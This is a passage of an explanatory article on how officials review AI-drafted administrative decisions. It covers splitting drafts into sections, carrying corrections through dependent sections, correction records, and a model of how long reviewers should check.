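# Human review of AI-drafted administrative decisions: separately checkable sections, correction and the limits of oversight

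## Administrative decisions and the AI tools that draft them

An administrative decision is a public authority's binding ruling on one person's or firm's case, normally issued in writing with reasons. Examples include granting a building permit, refusing a visa and setting a disability payment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) alone processed more than three million disability and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). Much of the work in deciding cases is reading files and writing up results, and authorities have begun to give some of it to language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. The model writes a draft, which has no legal effect until an official adopts it. The reviewer is the official who checks the draft and is accountable for the decision.

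If reviewers catch the model's mistakes, the authority saves time with little harm to the people it rules on. Any mistakes they miss go out under an official's signature. Splitting the draft into sections, each with a single purpose, can make checking easier because the reviewer can check and change each one separately. How far a draft can be split this way depends on what the decision contains.

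### The parts of a decision

In an invented case, a tenant asks for a housing allowance to cover her full rent of €650, and the authority grants part of it.

| Part | What it does | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | States what the authority grants, refuses or changes | €500 a month from 1 March |
| Facts found | States what the authority takes to be true | She lives alone, pays €650 in rent and earns €1,400 a month |
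| Evidence | Shows what the facts rest on | The lease and three payslips |
| Legal rule | States the provision that governs the case | The allowance equals rent, up to €600 for one person, minus a quarter of monthly income above €1,000 |
| Application | Connects the rule to the facts | Her rent exceeds the ceiling, so €600 counts; her wages are regular, so all of them count as income |
| Calculation | Works out the amount | 600 − 0.25 × (1,400 − 1,000) = 500 |
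| Notice of appeal rights | Tells her how to contest the decision | One month, in writing, to the appeals office |

The letter usually states the outcome first, although the reasoning reaches it near the end. The parts also depend on each other. If the draft wrongly gives a tenant's income as €1,800, the formula yields €400 and she loses €100 a month. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error because it occurred three steps earlier.

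Authorities make mistakes even in the standard notice at the end of a decision. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, the US federal audit body, describes an inspector general's review of automated decisions on benefits for survivors of veterans. Almost all the decisions and letters had legal or procedural problems, particularly in the required notifications. The review concerned automation in general rather than language models, but its findings are still a reason to check every part of the document, however routine.

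### What written reasons are for

Someone who receives a refusal needs the reasons to judge whether to challenge it, and on what ground. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) sends officers' decision notes with its refusals of visitor visas, study permits, work permits and most kinds of permanent residence application, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*.

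*When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked at McMaster University. The refusal letter listed her job duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting. She had never done this work or claimed to. A notice in the letter stated that the department had used generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) in processing the application, and that an officer had verified the content. Adé's lawyer asked for reconsideration and the department reopened the file. Adé was the one person certain to recognise the mistake, and she would not have seen it if the letter had stated only that her experience did not qualify.

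Appeal bodies compare a decision's reasons with the file. In *Kariminezhad v. Canada*, summarised by Dumitrescu (2026) in *Weekly Digest*, an immigration officer found too little proof of how long the applicant had worked and what the work involved. The file contained a second letter from the employer covering the qualifying period, with matching pay stubs, but the officer's reasons did not address them. The Federal Court granted judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful and reasonable.

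Writing reasons also helps officials check their own decisions. An official who must explain in writing why the evidence falls short has to look at it again, and sometimes changes their mind. This is partly why the duty to give reasons is so firmly established in law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, includes it in the right to good administration. Machine drafting puts this function of reasons most directly at risk, because an official can agree with a finished argument without having worked through it.

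### How a language model turns a file into a draft

Software first converts the case file into text, which introduces some misreadings of scans and handwriting. Files are often long, so many systems search them and select only the passages that look relevant. The model receives those passages with instructions, the legal provisions the agency wants applied, and perhaps a template.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything in front of it, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats the procedure until the draft is complete. The probability of a whole draft is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

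P(draft) = P(token 1 | file, instructions) × P(token 2 | file, instructions, token 1) × …

If the file contains a payslip showing €1,400, the model is very likely to continue "her monthly income is" with "€1,400", which is why drafts are mostly right. But the likely text can differ from what the file supports, especially where the file is thin, contradictory or unusual. Developers can have the model reread the file and check its own work before it finishes, which reduces errors but does not guarantee that none remain. Errors also spread because each token depends on the ones before it, so a wrong income early in the draft makes a wrong allowance likely later on.

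An agency can determine the outcome of a decision in two ways. It can let the model write freely and decide the outcome as it writes, or it can have an official or a rule-based program decide the outcome first and the model write reasons for it. The second design keeps the outcome under the agency's control, but the model will write a fluent justification for any outcome it is given, including a wrong one.

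Two kinds of error matter most for review. The first is a false statement, which the case file or the law contradicts. Adé's control circuits are an example, assuming the text came from the AI tool, as her lawyer believes; a mix-up with another applicant's file would look the same from outside. False statements can also concern the law. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports a Canadian ruling in which the judge found that such a citation had undermined the decision. People can make that mistake without AI, though language models have made it notorious.

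An omission is something relevant that the draft leaves out, like the second employer's letter in *Kariminezhad*. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A reviewer can check a statement by following its source citation, which links it to the passage in the case file or the law cited to support it. An omission has no citation to follow, so the reviewer has to read the whole file to notice it, which is work the draft was meant to save.

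### Summarising, recommending and writing

Public debate tends to conflate three uses of AI in casework: summarising the file, recommending an outcome (grant, refuse, or approve with conditions), and writing the decision text that the authority will send out. The reviewer needs to check a summary against the file and a recommendation against their own view of the case. Decision text needs both checks, plus a check that the stated reasons support the result.

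Authorities assign different levels of risk to the tasks these tools perform. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* classifies creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. It classifies making assessments and recommending options as medium-risk, provided that no tool refuses an application or recommends refusing it.

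In practice, the tiers overlap. A summary that leaves out the second employer's letter has largely decided the case, whatever tier it belongs to. A tool that writes a complete decision without having received an outcome also recommends one, because it must choose a result before it can give reasons for it. The Adé refusal fits this pattern. According to the Toronto Star's reporting, excerpted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the department's letter said that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. That may well be accurate, but if an officer refused the application because an invented job description did not meet the programme's requirements, the error still determined the officer's decision.

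### Automation bias and over-reliance

Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have read that description and thought it matched his client. Nobody outside the department knows what the officer saw, but research on people working with machines suggests a possible explanation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case requires. Over-reliance is narrower and means accepting a wrong output on a point the person would have got right alone.

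The tenant's case shows how automation bias, over-reliance and missed errors differ. An official who approves a correct draft after ten seconds shows automation bias, but no harm follows. An official who accepts the €1,800 figure, but would have copied €1,400 from the payslip if working unaided, has over-relied on the draft. If the payslip is so badly scanned that the same official would have read €1,800 anyway, the official misses the error but does no worse than without the tool. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore need to know how people perform without the tool, usually from a comparison group, as well as how many errors reviewers miss.

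### Where authorities use these tools

Official accounts from 2025 and 2026 show that summarising and retrieval are the uses furthest along. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a February briefing for its minister, lists creating summaries among the department's current uses of generative AI. The same note rules out generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications", which is consistent only if a summary does not count as support. In Britain, the Home Office had a policy search tool running by November 2025 and planned to bring an asylum case summarisation tool into live use in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). The VA uses machine learning to retrieve evidence for claims, but a tool for summarising the documents behind disability ratings was still in development or procurement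 in early 2026, as Nextgov/FCW reported.

Some announcements do not make clear how an agency uses AI. Michigan officials disclosed that the state's case reader for food assistance runs on Google Vertex AI (Daily Press, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Vertex hosts both generative models and other kinds of machine learning, so its name does not show what the case reader does.

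Authorities are more cautious about using AI for recommendations, especially to refuse applications. IRCC lets automated systems approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications and sends the rest to officers. In *Social Security Benefits*, the minister Western (2025) told Parliament that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment, which leaves room for AI advice. Thomas noted that the VA expects AI to become capable of "preliminary adjudication". FedScoop reported that, at the July 2026 hearing where Thomas testified, a department official said a trained employee decides every disability claim. That assurance does not cover the automated decisions on survivors' benefits that the inspector general had criticised. Having a person make the decision does not ensure its quality either. Employees told Hogan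 (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

Writing decision text is the least advanced use of AI in these official accounts. The VA uses machine learning to fill in parts of draft memos on veterans' exposure to toxic substances, a job that took 30 to 60 minutes by hand, but those memos only inform a decision. The department's much-quoted total of 367 AI uses includes many that are not in use. MeriTalk counts 138 deployed, 21 in pilot, 136 not yet deployed and 72 dropped. Most of the 28 uses in benefits processing had not been deployed.

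The clearest example of all three uses in one tool is a prototype in England for householder planning applications, such as extensions and loft conversions. It triages and summarises applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, according to the UK government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Its co-developer Google DeepMind (2026) says it also writes a first draft of the final report, including the rationale and proposed conditions, and supplies exact policy citations for the officer to verify. The tool is meant to cut processing from eight weeks to four. Testing began in May 2026 with Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils, and in early September the UK government still listed the tool as in alpha, its first test phase.

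The housing ministry's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG, 2026) promises that officers will still balance competing considerations. But a tool that drafts the rationale of a planning report seems bound to draft some of that balancing too. The promise then depends on officers redoing the weighing themselves. Google DeepMind describes them reviewing every line and editing the reasoning, but only evidence from practice can show whether they do this under a four-week target.

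### Old models in new studies

Research on that question lags behind the technology. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to see whether language tools could use case notes to track families' progress. The tools could flag progress and departures from plan but failed on case trajectories that called for a social worker's judgement. The paper appeared in April 2026 but used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. The team needed a model that could run on local machines because the notes were so sensitive. Other public-sector researchers face the same constraint, so the lag is unlikely to close soon.

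A model's error rate from 2024 is weak evidence about a model in use at the end of 2026. Findings about reviewers probably stay relevant for longer, since people have changed less than models have, but they don't automatically apply in other settings. A reviewer who sees an error in one draft out of fifty may read differently from one who sees an error in one out of three. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) concluded from a randomised trial that agencies need to evaluate such tools in the context where adjudicators will use them. Anyone applying a result to a benefits office or a planning department therefore needs to know its date, which model was used and what work the people in the study were doing.

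## How a draft is split into sections and how a correction carries through

A drafting system that works in sections starts from a template, a fixed list of the parts the document must contain. It gathers material for each part, writes the parts one at a time and joins them at the end. Correcting a mistake that the reviewer finds is difficult because other parts of the draft may depend on it.

### A refusal in six sections

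In a second invented case, a mother and her adult son rent a flat for €720 a month and apply for housing benefit. The formula is the same as in the tenant's case, but the rent ceiling for two people is €750, and the authority pays nothing if the result is under €50 a month. The system drafts a refusal.

| Section | Text in the draft | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | Two people live in the flat. The rent is €720. The mother earns €1,900 a month and the son €1,800, together €3,700 | The case file |
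| 2. Legal rule | For two people, the benefit equals rent, up to €750, minus a quarter of monthly household income above €1,000. The authority pays no amount under €50 | Household size |
| 3. Calculation | 720 − 0.25 × (3,700 − 1,000) = 45 | Rent, income, legal rule |
| 4. Outcome | The authority refuses the application | Calculation, legal rule |
| 5. Reasons | On €3,700 a month the household can pay almost all of its rent itself, and the remaining €45 is below the minimum | Sections 1 to 4 |
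| 6. Appeal notice | The household can contest the refusal in writing within one month | Outcome |

The draft contains one false statement. The son's payslip shows €1,800, but it covers March and April together, so he earns €900 a month. Household income is therefore €2,800, and the household is entitled to 720 − 0.25 × (2,800 − 1,000) = €270 a month, but the draft gives it nothing.

Whoever writes the template has to start from what the law requires. If the benefit statute requires a refusal to name the provision applied, the template needs a field for it, so that an empty field shows the provision is missing before the letter goes out. The VA's trouble with required notifications is a good reason to give the appeal notice its own section.

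*Enhancing legal document building with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Buffa, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) presents JusBuild, a drafting tool for judges. The paper's template for Italian civil judgments has five sections: the court and parties, the background, the parties' claims, the reasons and the decision. It has no section for a calculation or an appeal notice, so a benefits office could use the method but would need its own list of sections.

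A template can also restrict what each section may contain. *MedSWFlow* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that drafts case plans for hospital social workers. At the assessment stage, the tool is instructed not to propose interventions and to mark missing facts as unknown rather than guess at them. The facts section of a housing benefit decision could likewise state the household's income without saying whether it is too high.

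### Choosing the passages before writing

Next, the system searches for the passages each section needs: the lease and payslips for the facts, the provision in force for the legal rule, and the office's standard wording for the appeal notice.

Some systems also retrieve past decisions as models for the new one. JusBuild turns each section of each stored judgment into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. When the judge reaches a new section, the software compares every finished section with its counterparts in the stored judgments and adds up the distances:

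distance of a past judgment = δ(section 1) + δ(section 2) + … + δ(last finished section)

If a past judgment has no match for a section, the software uses the largest distance it found for that section. It then adds up the distances for each judgment and shows the judge the next section from the judgments with the smallest totals.

If some of the stored housing decisions that the model draws on were wrongful refusals, the model may lean towards refusing too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an audit for this effect. The auditor picks requests on which the model is uncertain without precedents, lets the system retrieve past cases, flips their recorded outcomes and measures how much the model's decisions change.

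It takes many runs even to find the requests that a model decides inconsistently. DeepSeek gave mixed answers to 65 requests when it decided each one four times. After 34 more runs of each, only 24 still had an approval rate between 25% and 75%. An agency that ran each case only a few times could easily mistake chance for the influence of a precedent.

The system should also highlight the relevant source passages before it writes, and write only from those, so that each statement can be traced to a few words in the source. Many tools instead write a sentence first and then add a citation. In one common method, which *LAQuer* (2025) uses for comparison, the citation points to an entire document, so a reviewer checking the son's wages would have to open the document and find the line.

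*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found that working in this order cut fact-checking time by almost 50%, with little effect on the accuracy of the citations. The models of that time are long out of date, but the saving may well hold for newer ones because it comes from giving people less to read. *LAQuer* notes that the approach requires more computation when the system produces the first draft.

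*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes one way for software to check the highlighted passages before they reach the draft. The model reads a document and returns a row for each statement, containing the type of fact, its value and a word-for-word quotation. A program searches the document for the quotation, and a rule admits the fact only if the quotation is found and that kind of document can establish that kind of fact. A payslip, for instance, can establish wages but not household size. Rejected facts stay on record with the reason for rejection.

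Handschuh and colleagues tested a model on questions about a portfolio of 100 agreements spread over 376 documents. When asked for complete lists, the model working alone at low effort got none of six questions exactly right. When the model extracted the facts and a set of rules then compiled the lists, all ten questions were answered correctly. The extraction had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question.

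The check can also lower accuracy. With a small open model, the strict quotation rule rejected correct values, and accuracy fell from 60% for the model alone to 45%. An agency that has to run a small model on its own machines for privacy would need to test for this.

The son's payslip would pass the check because the figure €1,800 is printed on it and a payslip can establish wages. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible wrong value can get through and that catching it requires a second reader or a cross-check. Here, the cross-check could be a compulsory field for the pay period. If that field contained "March and April", a program could divide the €1,800 by two, or at least flag the entry.

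The same restriction can apply to legal sources. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) concerns Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The paper's drafting procedure limited the reasons to facts and provisions the system had already extracted, because models tended to cite irrelevant or nonexistent provisions. This should prevent phantom citations like the one in the Canadian refugee case, as long as the extraction is correct.

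### How much the model needs to write

Once the facts are in place, most of the refusal does not need a language model. A program can copy the provision, do the sum, compare the result with €50 and insert the standard appeal notice, which leaves only the reasons to be written.

Software can stop the model from writing figures into a draft. In one of the designs Handschuh and colleagues describe, the model selects passages by number and writes the words around a gap left for the amount. The program then inserts the passages and the amount. It rejects any wording that contains a digit, so the model cannot add its own figure next to the correct one. The model can still choose an irrelevant passage or overlook an important one.

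Handschuh and colleagues have no measurements of this design, but they cite a related tool from a hackathon that wrote civil protection alerts. When the model filled fixed slots, the official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely. The figures come from the project's own files, and Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun the test.

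Asking a model to leave fixed text alone is less reliable. Older document automation programs, which ask questions and fill in a legal form, have existed since the 1980s. They produce clean forms but give people little help with writing a long account in their own words. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) tested whether a language model could add that help. The researchers wrote 15 flawed texts, five each for a complaint to a landlord, a sale contract and an employment contract. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, asked questions about what was missing and wrote a corrected version after the researchers answered.

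All five landlord letters met the instructions, and none of the 15 texts contained invented facts. But only one of the five employment contracts followed its template. The model had often changed wording that the template was meant to lock, for example by adding a date or altering a number. Five contracts are a tiny sample and newer models follow instructions better, but an agency can prevent such changes to an appeal deadline by keeping it in a field the model cannot write to.

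Buffa and colleagues go further and have the judge write the reasons without the model. Their tool, JusBuild, offers text for the decision section, where the language is more formulaic. A benefits office that copied this division would have the official write section 5 of the refusal without the tool. The office would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save, but officials would still check their own reasoning by having to write it out.

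### What the official sees and when

JusBuild divides both the writing and the checking of a judgment into sections. The judge works in an editor that follows the template's sections and shows suggestions for the current one alongside. Passages from past judgments appear separately from model-generated text, so the judge can tell where each suggestion came from. The judge can import a suggestion with or without edits, or ignore it.

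The published example shows why the judge still has to read the suggestions. In a dispute over unfair competition, the judge wrote in the reasons that the plaintiff's complaint was unfounded. One of the two generated decisions dismissed the claims, but the other ended with a remark that the outcome was unclear.

Buffa and colleagues measured how closely JusBuild's suggestions resembled the real decision sections, using 38 Italian and 173 American court decisions. They did not test it with judges. The better of their two models, GPT-4o mini, often matched or beat the most similar passage from a past judgment on this measure. Resemblance is a weak test for this purpose because sentences with opposite outcomes, such as "The court grants the application" and "The court refuses the application", can share almost all their words.

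MedSWFlow splits the writing into many more parts than the checking. The first of its five software layers sorts the referral notes into five modules, such as family context and available resources. The second turns these into a case profile that lists what is missing. The third runs six stages in a fixed order: assessment, problem analysis, goals, interventions, risks and evaluation. Each stage receives the results of earlier ones. The fourth layer writes the instructions for the model, and the fifth assembles everything into two documents for the social worker.

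The social worker therefore first sees the text as finished documents, when a mistake in the assessment may already have shaped the goals and interventions. Mao and colleagues list review panels for each stage as future work. Their three worked cases illustrate the tool but do not test it with users. In a companion study, expert social workers rated plans from the same workflow, but their ratings give little evidence of whether a busy practitioner would spot an error in one.

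The third design, described by Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues in *LLM Based Multi-Agent Generation of Semi-structured Documents from Semantic Templates*, is aimed directly at public administration. It divides the work on each section among three agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. The first works out what the section of an example document is for and what data it needs. The second looks for that data in what the user has already supplied and asks for anything missing. The third writes the section. The system then adds the user's answers to its stored information and moves on to the next section in reading order.

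Asking only about gaps saves the official time, but the system would not ask about a value that is present and wrong, such as the son's €1,800. If the official supplied €900 and the system added it to the running store without deleting €1,800, later sections could draw on either figure. Musumeci and colleagues warn that data in distant parts of a document can depend on each other, which makes step-by-step drafting risky.

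In their experiments, they refined the agents' instructions on GPT-3.5 Turbo without involving users. With an early version of the instructions, the second agent asked for the name of a university that the user had already given. Current models are unlikely to make that mistake, so the paper is more useful for its design than for its results.

None of these projects shows whether officials catch more errors when they review a draft in sections. Researchers have run trials with people on other tools, including the Default Assistant and a question-drafting tool in Colorado.

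### When one correction makes other sections wrong

Suppose the reviewer opens the payslip, notices that it covers two months and changes the household income to €2,800. The facts are now right, but the letter contradicts itself. The calculation still uses €3,700, the outcome is still a refusal, and the reasons still explain why the household can afford its rent.

A section is dependent if its content must change when an earlier one is corrected. Software can find dependent sections by following arrows from each piece of information to whatever uses it:

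income → calculation → outcome → reasons and appeal notice

The dependency arrows work best when they start from single facts. A new household size changes the rent ceiling in the legal rule and then whatever depends on that ceiling, while a new income figure doesn't affect the rule. If the software tracked only whole sections, it would mark everything else as out of date after any edit to the facts, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

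The refusal stands if the corrected income is above €3,680, because 720 − 0.25 × (income − 1,000) is then below 50. If the true income had been €3,690, the result would have been €47.50. The application would still have failed, but the letter would have needed a new calculation and new figures in the reasons.

In *LEDGER*, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a system that maps such dependencies automatically. It splits a document into units such as paragraphs and tables, then uses a language model to look for links between them. Some links are explicit, like "see section 3", while others are implicit, which the model identifies by assessing whether one unit would stop making sense without the other. When a user asks for an edit, the system gives the model the target unit, the units it relies on and those that rely on it. Afterwards it checks that cross-references still point to existing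 content, that terms still match and that related passages are still consistent in meaning.

In 1,900 editing tests on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of results that passed the consistency checks rose from 56% to 76% on average, and the share that met every criterion rose from 41% to 78%. Removing the dependency tracking lowered the share that passed the consistency checks to 62%.

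Part of the gain may come from the choice of comparison. The baseline model saw the entire document but changed only the section the user had named, so it could not repair anything elsewhere. The checks covered references, terminology and structure, and a document with a wrong benefit amount can pass all of them. Wang and colleagues did not test the system with users.

A benefits office has an easier problem than the one LEDGER was built for. Its letters follow a template, so someone who knows the law can map the links between sections once by hand instead of relying on a model to find them. Corrections that change the outcome are hard because a grant needs parts that a refusal lacks, such as a start date and payment details, so the system has to switch templates halfway through. LEDGER's consistency was lowest, at 54%, on edits that moved or renumbered sections.

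Before the letter goes out, the software should compare the sections again. It needs exact rules for figures. The income in the reasons must equal the income in the facts, and the outcome must be a refusal if the result is under €50 and a grant otherwise. A general measure of similarity in meaning would probably miss a sentence in which only the amount had changed.

These comparisons find only contradictions. The original draft would have passed all of them despite the wrong income, because its six sections were consistent with each other. The comparisons would flag a problem only after the reviewer had found the error and corrected it in one place.

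### Three ways to carry the correction through

The reviewer can edit everything by hand, which leaves the correct parts of the letter alone and makes the reviewer think through the new result. But the reviewer may miss a passage that needs changing. A search for "3,700" finds the calculation and one phrase in the reasons, but not "€45", "refuses" or the claim that the household can pay almost all of its rent. That last claim contains no figure, so it is the most likely to be missed.

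Another option is to regenerate only one section. This is quick and suits a section on which nothing else depends, such as the reasons after a change of wording. In the housing case, it can do harm. If the reviewer corrects the income to €2,800 and regenerates only the reasons, the model still receives the outcome "refuse". It might then leave out the income and justify the refusal in some other way, which would make the mistake harder to notice than it was before the correction.

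Regenerating all the dependent sections avoids that, provided the system works in the right order: calculation, outcome, reasons, appeal notice. A rule-based program can handle the first two at once. The software that Handschuh and colleagues use removes a conclusion as soon as one of its premises is removed, so removing the €3,700 would also remove the €45. But the program never withdraws a request it has sent to a language model, so having the model write new reasons requires a new, separately numbered request.

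The drawback is that the model rewrites passages that were already right. If the official had added to the reasons that the son planned to move out in June, regeneration could delete that sentence. A mistake in the correction also spreads further. A reviewer who typed €280 instead of €2,800 would get a consistent letter awarding the full €720.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents by rewriting them. They gave documents from 52 lines of work to 19 models and asked them to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was 50%.

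About 80% of the damage came from a few large failures, so several clean regenerations in a row are weak evidence that the next one will be clean. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones tended to corrupt it, and altered text is harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing paragraph.

The 25% figure would be too pessimistic for a benefits office, whose letters are short and mostly need one or two corrections rather than twenty. On documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT 5.4, one of the best models, scored 97.3% after two edits. The tasks were also harder than updating an income figure, and models have been improving fast. Laban and colleagues found that the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between two OpenAI models released 16 months apart. Still, a letter that is 97% intact may give the wrong appeal deadline.

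The safest arrangement combines the three methods. The program recalculates the amount and the outcome and inserts the matching appeal notice, the model proposes new reasons, and the software copies every other field unchanged. The official sees the old and new reasons side by side and can keep their own sentences. Any changed section loses its earlier approval, so the official has to accept it again. This takes longer than a single click, but five of the six sections have changed, and so far the official has checked only the facts.

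Reviewers will sometimes start with the outcome, changing a refusal to a grant because it looks wrong. The software should then follow the arrows backwards and prompt the official to identify which fact or rule they disagree with. Otherwise the letter would award money based on a calculation that still shows €45.

### What a correction record should hold

Most editing software can show which words have changed. In the housing case, it would show only a few altered digits in the facts and a rewritten paragraph in the reasons. A useful record also needs to show that the digits were wrong and that the paragraph changed as a result.

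| Entry | In the housing case |
|---|---|
| Section and version | Facts, version 1 replaced by version 2 |
| Text before and after | Son's monthly wages: €1,800, now €900 |
| Evidence | Son's payslip, pay period March to April |
| Kind of change | False statement (other options: omission, new evidence, wording) |
| Person and time | Name of the reviewer, date and time |
| Effect on other sections | Calculation from €45 to €270; outcome from refusal to grant; reasons regenerated and edited; appeal notice replaced |
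| New approvals | Time at which the reviewer accepted each changed section |
| Origin of the draft | Model version, instructions and retrieved passages |

Reviewers will be most tempted to skip the entry for the kind of change, but it is the one the agency needs most. It lets the agency distinguish corrected incomes from corrected commas in a month's records, see that two-month payslips keep causing false statements, and add the field for the pay period.

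A record of how a draft was produced lets someone reconstruct what went wrong. Handschuh and colleagues store every model answer with its date, the model and the messages sent to it, so that they can replay a run later. They also distinguish between different failures: a call that returned nothing, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and a fact that nobody knows. In a benefits file, "income unknown" and "the software crashed while reading the payslip" need different responses. A layered design does not automatically provide such logging. MedSWFlow separates inputs, stages and outputs, but Mao and colleagues say that systematic logs and version tracking still have to be built.

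Some systems add a second language model that comments on the draft before the official sees it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a drafting system for scientific manuscripts in which such a model advises but the human author decides whether to approve. The system logs the advice next to the author's decision. If the advice and the decisions keep diverging, the model may be too lenient or unsuited to the subject. In a benefits office, the officials could equally be approving too much, and someone would have to reread a sample of cases to find the cause.

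The record should also include sections that the reviewer accepted unchanged, so that the agency can calculate how often corrections occur as well as count them. The agency should keep the original draft too, which laws on keeping first drafts may require anyway. Even with a complete record, if reviewers correct the facts in 2% of cases, the agency cannot tell from the record whether the drafts are very good or the reviewers are missing most of the errors. If the official had never opened the son's payslip, for example, the record would show six sections accepted without change.

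## What a model of checking predicts for whole and split drafts

When a correction record doesn't show how many errors were missed, a mathematical model can predict how many a sensible reviewer would miss, given how often drafts are wrong and how long errors take to find. Lijo (2026) built such a model in *Counting the Bandages* to work out how much time AI drafting saves after subtracting the time later lost to missed errors.

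In the model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer knows how often drafts are wrong and wants to keep the total time low. These assumptions are all doubtful in a benefits office, but the simple case is a useful place to start.

### How much checking pays

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

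chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The curve comes from search theory, which began with US Navy work in the 1940s. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) lists it among the most frequently used curves. It fits someone who searches steadily with no idea where the error is.

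An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. An escaped error, one still in the document after review, costs c minutes later on, for example in complaints and appeals. The expected cost of checking for V minutes is therefore

V + q × (chance found × R + chance missed × c)

One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected later work. The saving is q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ, which shrinks as V grows. Setting it equal to one gives the best stopping point:

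best checking time = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time it takes, so the best checking time is zero. Above q†, the share of drafts that still contain an error after the best amount of checking is q × e^(−V/κ) = q × (q†/q) = q†, which doesn't depend on the original error rate.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

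| Drafts with an error before review | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

An agency that switched from a tool with errors in 20% of drafts to one with errors in 2% would save 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many wrong decisions would go out because the reduced checking would offset the tool's improvement. Decisions become more accurate only when the tool is so good that reviewers stop checking altogether.

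Making errors easier to find does improve decisions. If source citations halved κ to 2.5 minutes, q† would fall to 0.42% and half as many errors would escape. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time would also fall, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. On this model, good citations would prevent more wrong decisions than a somewhat more accurate language model would.

Before it stops checking, an agency has to show that its error rate is below q†. With Lijo's numbers, showing this with 95% confidence takes 352 checked drafts of the same kind of case with no errors.

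### Whose minutes count

The result depends heavily on c, and much of that cost falls on people outside the office. A household that loses €270 a month bears that loss whether or not it appeals. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh their own gains and losses rather than their institution's. In the model, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can switch the worker's best choice from checking the AI's work to accepting it unread, even without psychological bias.

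In Lijo's example, an official who bears only 60 of the 600 minutes has a q† of 5/50, or 10%. If the tool is wrong 9% of the time, that official would sensibly approve every draft unread.

A backlog has a similar effect. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derived the same kind of threshold and logarithmic rule from a queueing model in which every minute spent on one draft delays all the cases behind it. If that delay doubles the cost of a reviewer's minute, q† in Lijo's example rises to about 1.7%. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a shift towards riskier drafts lengthened the queue so much that the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, so reviewers checked a smaller range of drafts even though more drafts needed checking.

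Errors that reviewers miss also create work later. In another example, AI drafting cut the average staff time per case from 60 minutes to 51, but waiting times grew unless the office had already been running at more than about 76% of capacity. Waits grew because a few missed errors came back as long repair jobs and held up the other cases.

Rewarding accuracy does not easily fix this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who never checks its drafts scores 99%, one percentage point below a perfect reviewer. An agency that ranks officials by accuracy would struggle to tell the two apart.

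### The cost of over-trust

Now suppose the reviewer believes that drafts are m times more reliable than they are. As long as the reviewer still does some checking, m times as many errors escape, and the total loss per draft is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes

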